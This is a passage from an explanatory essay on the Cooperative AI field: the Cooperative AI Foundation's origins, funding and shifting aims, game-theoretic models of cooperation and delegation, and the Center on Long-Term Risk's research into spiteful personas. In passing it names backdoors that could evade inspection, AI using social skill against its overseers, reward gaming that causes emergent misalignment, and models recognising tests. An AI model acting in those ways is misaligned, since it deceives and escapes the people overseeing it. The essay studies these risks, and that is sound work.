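
None of the six seems to have answered Shah directly. The closest thing to a reply is Dafoe's interview with 80,000 Hours, where he described the programme as a portfolio covering all three kinds of cooperation. He was mostly concerned with cooperation between AI systems, but like Shah he found AI that helps people reach agreement very promising. His example was the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system in which language models summarize a group's views on a policy question and draft a statement that its members can endorse. The researchers reported that its drafts were better than those written by people they had hired for the same task. Because the system works for everyone in the group, it can be even-handed without being disloyal to anyone.

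The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also challenged a claim that the Cheriton School attributes to the six, that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. He objected that an agent has to cooperate well to be good at almost any job, so companies will pay for this skill. Dafoe conceded that nearly any programme of AI development would produce some of it, but argued that extra investment would make it arrive earlier relative to other abilities, as with research on safety. This claim is weaker than the one from 2021 and easier to defend.

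Dafoe named Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman among the people who disagree with him. As he understands them, they expect highly capable AI systems to become very good at cooperating without special effort. Dafoe answered that people can read one another partly because they are alike, whereas AI systems may have stranger goals. A bargainer also has little reason to let the other side inspect its network, and even an inspection could miss a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a system behave completely differently.

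Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would rather have AI that is brilliant at a subject like materials science and naive about people, because humans could manage it more easily. Dafoe replied that rapid technical progress will cause disruptions, and that societies will need better cooperation to cope with them. This doesn't remove the worry that AI systems could use social skill against the people in charge of them. It would help if the systems reliably cared about those people, but the programme leaves the systems' dispositions to others.

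### How the foundation came about

The commentary also announced a new organisation, the Cooperative AI Foundation. An early version of the foundation's website described it as a forthcoming charity with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that funded research on improving the quality of life of future generations. The prospective trustees were Amodei, Ruairi Donnelly and three of the commentary's six authors, Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield.

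GovAI, the research institute whose founding director was Dafoe, wrote in its 2021 annual report that the earlier paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, had "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation". The foundation was incorporated on 30 June 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document*, and registered as a charity on 12 December 2022, according to the Commission's *Governance* record. The funder was renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022, as the EA Forum notes, and later Macroscopic Ventures, so sources credit the same $15 million to different names.

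The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, according to its *Announcements*, was $500,000 for Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The Swiss funder added $3 million. The lab aimed to develop game theory for advanced autonomous agents, focusing on how to achieve cooperation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also took an interest in the foundation, and said in its 2021 annual report that it hoped its work on the basic concepts of Cooperative AI would feed into the foundation's benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Clifton later became a trustee of the foundation, which lists him as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. The 2020 agenda and the 2020 paper had begun as separate efforts, but people from both were by then working through the foundation.

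### The first mission statement

The Cooperative AI Foundation's mission was to support research that would "improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity". In an early explanation, the foundation defined cooperative intelligence as the *skills* needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, but added that researchers still had to define those skills fully. Advanced AI included the powerful systems expected in ten to twenty years and the networks of people and organisations around them.

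The foundation called the benefit of all humanity its "fundamental concern" and warned that some advances in Cooperative AI might not benefit everyone. In this statement, it describes the machines as having skills but doesn't require them to share its prosocial aim.

The foundation still has to decide whether "the benefit of all" in its mission allows a project that raises total welfare but leaves some people worse off. The term "joint welfare" in the 2020 paper is ambiguous in the same way. The foundation promised to take different perspectives and values into account, but that doesn't settle the question.

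The foundation also asked whether a project was likely to happen without its money. This favours skills that mainly help the other side of a deal or people outside it. Companies have good reason to pay for AI agents that win their customers a larger share of a deal, but much less reason to pay for these skills.

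## How the aim was restated from 2022 to 2026

Clifton put the mutual-gains view most plainly in 2022, in a footnote to a series of posts written with colleagues about conflict between powerful AI systems: "The goal of Cooperative AI is not to make agents prosocial." They added that the field helps agents cooperate more effectively while their preferences stay fixed. Dafoe and colleagues had taken only *fundamental* preferences as given, leaving open which preferences count as fundamental. Clifton was then working with both the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but wrote the posts as an employee of the Center, so the footnote does not state the foundation's policy.

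### Promising to build a prosocial agent

Clifton and colleagues allowed one exception. The field's research might help self-interested principals to commit themselves, believably, to building prosocial agents.

The choice between agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this would achieve. Each principal gets 1 if both build prosocial agents and 0 if neither does, but each prefers a self-interested agent whatever the other builds. When each can promise to build a prosocial agent if and only if the other does, and can check the other's work, both build prosocial agents and get 1. The principals are no kinder than before, but they use their agents' kindness as a commitment device, so Clifton and colleagues count the arrangement as an improvement in the *principals'* cooperative capabilities.

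Self-interested agents could also make conditional promises to each other. But somebody has to word each promise for a particular situation, whereas a prosocial objective also covers situations that nobody foresaw. However, the other principal has to verify that objective inside a trained network and trust that nobody retrains the agent after the inspection. A commitment to prosocial objectives also protects only the people who are party to it. Two sellers could commit to building agents that care about each other, and their buyers would be worse off.

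### Preferences that skill cannot repair

In the same posts, Clifton and colleagues list three kinds of technical work against AI conflict. The first is Cooperative AI, which improves the cooperative capabilities of self-interested parties. The second is helping AI systems understand what people in a dispute want despite those people's biases, such as assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. The third is changing what the agents themselves want, for instance by avoiding training environments that favour spite.

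They avoid contradicting the footnote by using the name "Cooperative AI" only for the first kind. Their reason for wanting the last kind is that some conflicts have no solution that better skills could find. Take the two countries that dispute a territory worth 10, where a war would give Row 4 and Column 2 on average. If each cares only about itself, both prefer any division that gives Row between 4 and 8. Suppose instead that each subtracts *s* times the other's payoff from its own. Row then accepts a share *x* only if

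*x* − *s*(10 − *x*) ≥ 4 − 2*s*

and the same reasoning for Column gives an upper limit on *x*. When *s* is 0.5, Row needs at least 5.33 and Column will concede at most 6.67, so the range of peaceful divisions has shrunk from 4 to about 1.3. When *s* is above 1 there is no such range. Each side would rather fight than accept any division, and the ability to make promises or reveal information cannot help two parties who have no deal to reach.

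Clifton and colleagues thought that trainers might keep a system from becoming spiteful even if its other goals went wrong, provided they adjusted the training before the system learned to behave well just to get through training. Like Clifton's March 2021 update, this approach shapes a system's preferences without aiming to make it prosocial.

### Goals that "also" promote social welfare

A later definition seems to go further. *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner* (2024), by a member of the foundation's staff, lists six descriptions of the field that the writer gathered while preparing for a job interview there. Some were about studying cooperation, some about tools that foster it and some about agents with the right capabilities. The paper concludes that the field had no settled definition. It calls the most useful definition of cooperative intelligence an agent's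 "ability to achieve their goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many kinds of other agents.

Without the words about social welfare, this is the account of general intelligence that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in 2007, in which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals, whatever they are, in many environments. The question is how much the word "also" adds. Suppose Ben's agent can make one of three deals with a supplier, and if they make no deal, both get 0.

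| | Ben | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deal 1** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Deal 2** | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| **Deal 3** | 4 | 7 | 11 |

A self-interested agent is indifferent between Deals 1 and 2 and will never choose Deal 3. "Also" most naturally favours Deal 2, which achieves Ben's goal in full and helps the supplier as well. An agent with even the slightest goodwill towards the supplier will prefer Deal 2 to Deal 1, and Ben is no worse off. An agent will choose Deal 3 over Deal 2 only if its weight on the supplier is above 1/3, and Ben then loses 1. On the natural reading, then, "also" adds a way of breaking ties, which falls well short of a prosocial objective.

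Even this may be too much, because the definition concerns an ability, and an agent that could find Deal 2 but settles for Deal 1 still has that ability. The post also treats the term as a capability, the kind that agents in a social dilemma would need to reach a collectively better outcome.

Measuring cooperative intelligence does require a welfare function, however, because whoever scores the agent has to say how much welfare each deal promotes. If the score adds up the payoffs, Deal 3 gets the highest score. A company that trained its agents to raise that score would teach them to give away some of their principals' gains, even if the definition of cooperative intelligence still fit the mutual-gains view.

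The foundation's other texts keep the welfare part of the definition more consistently than the part about the agent's own goals. Hammond, in *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, a talk by the foundation's research director, described the purpose as improving artificial agents' cooperative intelligence and so their ability to increase the joint welfare of humans, machines and groups of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 strategy makes cooperative intelligence the subject of the whole field and illustrates it with what humans have built together, from agriculture to digital technology. On its mission page, the Cooperative AI Foundation calls cooperative intelligence a set of skills, as before, and defines cooperative *capabilities* as those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments. It wants these to advance faster than capabilities that are equally useful for deceiving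 or disempowering others. (It has also shortened "the benefit of all humanity" in its mission to "the benefit of all".)

A definition of a capability by its effect on welfare is hard to apply because that effect depends on who has the capability and what they want. The ability to make credible commitments, for example, raises welfare when two traders have it and lowers welfare when an extortionist does. Few skills will meet the definition if most agents are ruthless, and nearly all will if most are well disposed. So even someone who intends to work only on skills needs a view about agents' motives to apply the definition.

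Researchers call a game "fully cooperative" when all the agents share one reward. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, similarly warn that observers who see such agents working smoothly together may conclude that the agents are morally aligned, when they have only maximised the shared reward.

### "Genuine solution vs. wishful thinking?"

In January 2022, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gave a seminar for the foundation titled *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*. He asked whether designers should give agents "prosocial inclinations", then asked, "Genuine solution vs. wishful thinking?" He answers neither question in the slides, though most of the talk concerns techniques that work without such inclinations. He also asked whether some human limitations prevent disasters, since people may fail to follow a chain of reasoning that ends badly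 for everyone.

One example is a network of self-driving cars. A designer could give all the cars a shared objective, in effect making them one agent, or have each car act for its occupant. Conitzer notes that more people may adopt the cars if they act for their occupants. The prosocial design may produce better traffic per car but still do less good if people refuse to buy the cars.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI*, which Conitzer wrote with Caspar Oesterheld the following year, does not repeat the question about prosocial inclinations. Conitzer and Oesterheld start from the game in which two agents undercut each other's quality until the service is worthless, although both care mostly about quality. They point out that the same game describes two agents that are each perfectly aligned with one of two groups of people whose aims differ slightly. Alignment alone does not prevent the bad result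 on either interpretation. Their remedies change the agents' situation or reasoning and leave their objectives unchanged.

Another of their examples involves principals who are already altruistic. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2, while each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town at 3 and cares nothing for the other town. If both give to the climate, each values the result at 40,000. If both give locally, each gets 30,000. If one gives locally while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both funds give locally. Although the funds are altruistic, they care about different people, so they face the same problem as selfish players. A fund would have to put a weight of more than 1/2 on the other fund's values before it gave to the climate unprompted.

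If AI systems manage the funds and can read each other's code, they can replace the fragile rule that requires identical programs. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that eventually reaches an outright "cooperate". Each simulation copies that result, so both programs cooperate. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects gets 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 on average, while one that always cooperates gets 3.

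Parties can also disarm in small steps. Conitzer's slides use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Red first adds a line to its program that makes it cooperate with probability 40%. If Blue refuses to add a similar line, it gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 it gets if they keep taking turns until both are almost certain to cooperate. Refusing later also gives less than 2. The steps have to be small because if Red began with 60%, Blue could stop there and get 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Each side must also be able to verify the other's last step before taking its own.

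Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge weaknesses in the older remedy, repeated play. In a model of players who learn of one another's defections through a social network, a gradual change in conditions can make the largest group able to sustain cooperation drop suddenly from everyone to no one. If there are several cooperative equilibria, each player may also hold out for the one it slightly prefers, and all of them may lose. Agents that cared equally about everyone would have less reason to hold out, provided they agreed on how to add up everyone's interests.

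### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, gave the two aims a common mathematical setting. A *delegation game* has several principals with one agent each, and only the agents act. Every outcome gives payoffs to both the agents and the principals, and an agent's payoff may differ from its principal's. The measure of success is the principals' welfare, defined as their average payoff.

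In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). The cars' own payoffs are:

| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the average is 3. The best possible average is 4, which they get by taking different roads. They could do this fairly by tossing a coin for the autobahn, which gives each an expected 4, but the loser would rather join the winner on the autobahn (3) than take the beachfront (2), so they need some way to hold each other to the result. Sourbut and colleagues also define an *ideal* welfare, here 6, which would require each car to have the autobahn to itself.

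They separate four things that can go wrong:

- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. To compare them, one lists each party's payoff in every outcome, subtracts the average and rescales the list to a standard length, so that the units no longer matter. Alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two lists. It is 1 when the preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite.
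- **Individual capability** is how near the agent comes to its best reply to what the others do, on a scale from its worst available reply (0) to its best (1).
- **Collective alignment** is how closely the agents' preferences match one another, measured by how far each is from an imaginary agent that wants only the agents' total welfare.
- **Collective capability** is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents manage to close. If the two cars, each a flawless driver of its own interests, reached an average of 3.5, theirs would be 0.5.

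These measures show what a designer gives up by choosing each aim. The next table applies them to the first Prisoner's Dilemma (each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5), using the averages and straight-line distances that Sourbut and colleagues chose for their experiments.

| Both agents | Individual alignment | Collective alignment | Principals get |
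|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interested** | 1 | 0.11 | 0, 0 |
| **Prosocial, w = 0.5** | 0.74 | 0.45 | 1, 1 |
| **Prosocial, w = 1** | 0.47 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Self-interested, with a believable conditional promise** | 1 | 0.11 | 1, 1 |

Raising *w* makes the agents more aligned with each other and less aligned with their principals. The conditional promise changes neither kind of alignment and raises collective capability from 0 to 1. Sourbut and colleagues remark in a footnote that the only thing to do in a *true* Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, and that agents with better cooperative capabilities would not be facing one. This is the mutual-gains view, in which the skill lies in changing the game.

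Without such skill, agents that serve their principals perfectly can still be nearly worthless to them. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each principal 99, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defection gives the defector's principal 100 and the other 0. Two perfectly rational agents, each perfectly aligned with its principal, will defect. Each principal then gets 1 instead of 99, a loss of 98 on a scale from 0 to 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the share lost can be arbitrarily close to 100%. They prove the same for certain games with many actions in which the agents' preferences are almost identical, much as in the quality game.

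Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals fall short of their best average payoff:

loss ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the cost of misalignment, in which n is the number of principals, IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, m̂ᵢ is how strongly principal i's payoffs vary between outcomes, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The bracket is the cost of poor play, measured in the agents' welfare. Their welfare in the worst equilibrium is w₀, and the worst that their individual mistakes could bring is w_ε. The bracket adds what they lose through those mistakes to the part of the gap between w₀ and the best outcome w* that their collective capability, CC, fails to close. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder R is the cost of *miscalibration*, which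 arises when the agents' payoffs give the parties different relative weights than the principals' payoffs do.

The calibration term can remain even if every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, alone and together. The first two terms then vanish, but the theorem guarantees only a Pareto-efficient outcome, which may not give the principals their highest welfare. For example, deals worth (10, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 4) are all Pareto-efficient, so agents could settle on any of them. If the principals count equally, the loss in their combined payoff is then 0, 2 or 3.

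Which deal the agents choose depends on their units. Suppose they maximise the sum of their own payoffs, and the second agent multiplies its principal's payoffs by some factor. If the factor is below 2, the agents pick (10, 1). If it is 3, the three deals total 13, 15 and 16, so the agents pick (4, 4) and the principals together lose 3, where the theorem allows a loss of up to 4 here. If it is exactly 2, every deal totals 12, and only then might the agents settle on (6, 3). Rescaling leaves an agent perfectly aligned, because it still ranks every outcome and every gamble exactly as its principal does.

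Supporters of the mutual-gains view need not compare one person's gains with another's if they only want Pareto efficiency. If they want the highest welfare, somebody has to set an exchange rate between people's gains, and each principal would like an agent with the larger scale. In the example, the second principal gets 4 with the scale at 3 and only 1 with honest units.

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theorem's bounds on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9 and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. When everything else went well, collective alignment capped the principals' welfare. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the bounds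 became looser.

In another set of experiments, they tried to estimate the four measures from a limited record of outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer who sees agents play at only one level of skill may never see what they could have achieved, and watching them together does not show how each would do alone. The difficulty of estimating capability is a problem for a field that aims to improve capabilities. The model is also simple, because each principal has exactly one agent and does not act directly.

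### The foundation's aims in 2025 and 2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation now distinguishes capabilities from dispositions and studies both. It introduces the distinction in the first lesson of its course, *1 What is Cooperative AI?*, which defines the field as improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all. In a later lesson, *4 Cooperative Agents*, the foundation asks students to imagine choosing between an assistant that always puts the common good first and one that puts the student first. It expects most people and companies to want the assistant that negotiates good deals for them. It wants agents that cooperate well and that people are also likely to deploy. In the same lesson, it still teaches inequity aversion as a way to train cooperative agents, then asks why AI companies would avoid it without outside pressure and agreements with one another.

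After a workshop at its summer retreat in 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation proposed in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that researchers spend less effort testing language models on games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. These games are too simple to predict behaviour elsewhere, and they probably appear in the models' training data. Rewording a game can change how a model plays, even when the game itself stays the same. A model may cooperate because it isn't pursuing any goal competently, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a more strategic successor would act. It may also recognise that it is being tested.

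The foundation would instead study separate properties of agents, asking how each affects interactions between agents and how strongly a given agent has it. Its list includes both aims. *Altruism* covers an agent's willingness to make itself materially worse off to benefit others and to strive for higher social welfare. *Positional preferences* cover spite and the wish to end up ahead of others. The list also includes a tendency to look for Pareto improvements, a willingness to keep commitments when doing so is to the agent's disadvantage, and *exploitability*, which is how easily others can take advantage of the agent.

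The foundation makes no claim about which of these properties are desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use it. This caution is reasonable, because an altruistic agent that is easily exploited keeps cooperating with a committed defector, while in the apple-harvesting experiments of 2018 a single envious agent preserved the orchard for everyone. The foundation has also moved away from the 2020 position, which left preferences largely to another field, and now treats them as a subject of study without an agreed target. For some properties, it expects commercial incentives to be too strong for regulation, and thinks the useful question may be how to limit the harm from agents that have them.

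A capability and a disposition can be hard to separate even in principle. A commenter on the beginner's post gave the example of building trust, which is a skill with trade-offs, since the AI best suited to earning trust is probably not also the best at lying. If so, a developer who trains for the skill will also get some of the disposition.

Much of the current work still fits the mutual-gains view. On its website, the Cooperative AI Foundation presents CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that could support "mutually beneficial outcomes between AI agents". According to the foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026), Hammond's list of promising research areas at the school included evaluations of many agents together and ways to detect and prevent collusion.

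### The Center on Long-Term Risk's aims in 2025 and 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk has moved further towards working on agents' preferences, though for a different purpose from that of someone designing a prosocial agent. Its *About us* gives its current focus as "harmful propensities in AI systems and cooperation failures between such systems", whereas Clifton's agenda was mainly about cooperation failures. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes two narrower programmes, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on the undesirable *personas*, or bundles of related character traits, that language models can acquire in training.

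The programme on safe Pareto improvements continues the mutual-gains side of the 2020 agenda. The Center has begun drafting policies that it hopes AI companies will adopt, so that advanced systems are more likely to use these improvements when they bargain.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's programme on personas grew out of an effort to measure dangerous traits. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed identifying the properties that make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict, and testing current systems for them. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* shifts the emphasis to understanding and steering how such properties arise, and the Center now also considers motives for causing suffering outside conflict. In its summary of this work, the Center names spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as the traits that concern it.

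One source of these traits is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more generally. The Center helped discover the effect, and later showed that examples of a model gaming its reward can also cause it. Its researchers led work on *inoculation prompting*, in which trainers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to adopt it as its normal character.

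The Center on Long-Term Risk is cautious about acting on such findings. Its *Summer Update 2025* (2025) explains that many intuitive measures against extreme suffering backfire, and that the Center is building tools for deciding when it can safely intervene on a trait like spite. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that both programmes were still running.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has helped to pay for one part of this work, although shaping preferences lay outside Cooperative AI as Clifton and colleagues defined it in 2022. The Center's researchers have been investigating whether models become spiteful when they learn by playing *constant-sum games*, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. There is a simple reason to suspect it. Suppose the payoffs always total 10, and an agent subtracts *s* times the other player's payoff from its own. Its score is then

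own − *s*(10 − own) = (1 + *s*) · own − 10*s*

which rises with its own payoff for any *s* of 0 or more. A spiteful agent and a merely self-interested one therefore make the same choices and earn the same rewards, and nothing in the training favours one over the other. The two come apart only in mixed-motive games, where a spiteful agent will give up points of its own to make the other player lose more.
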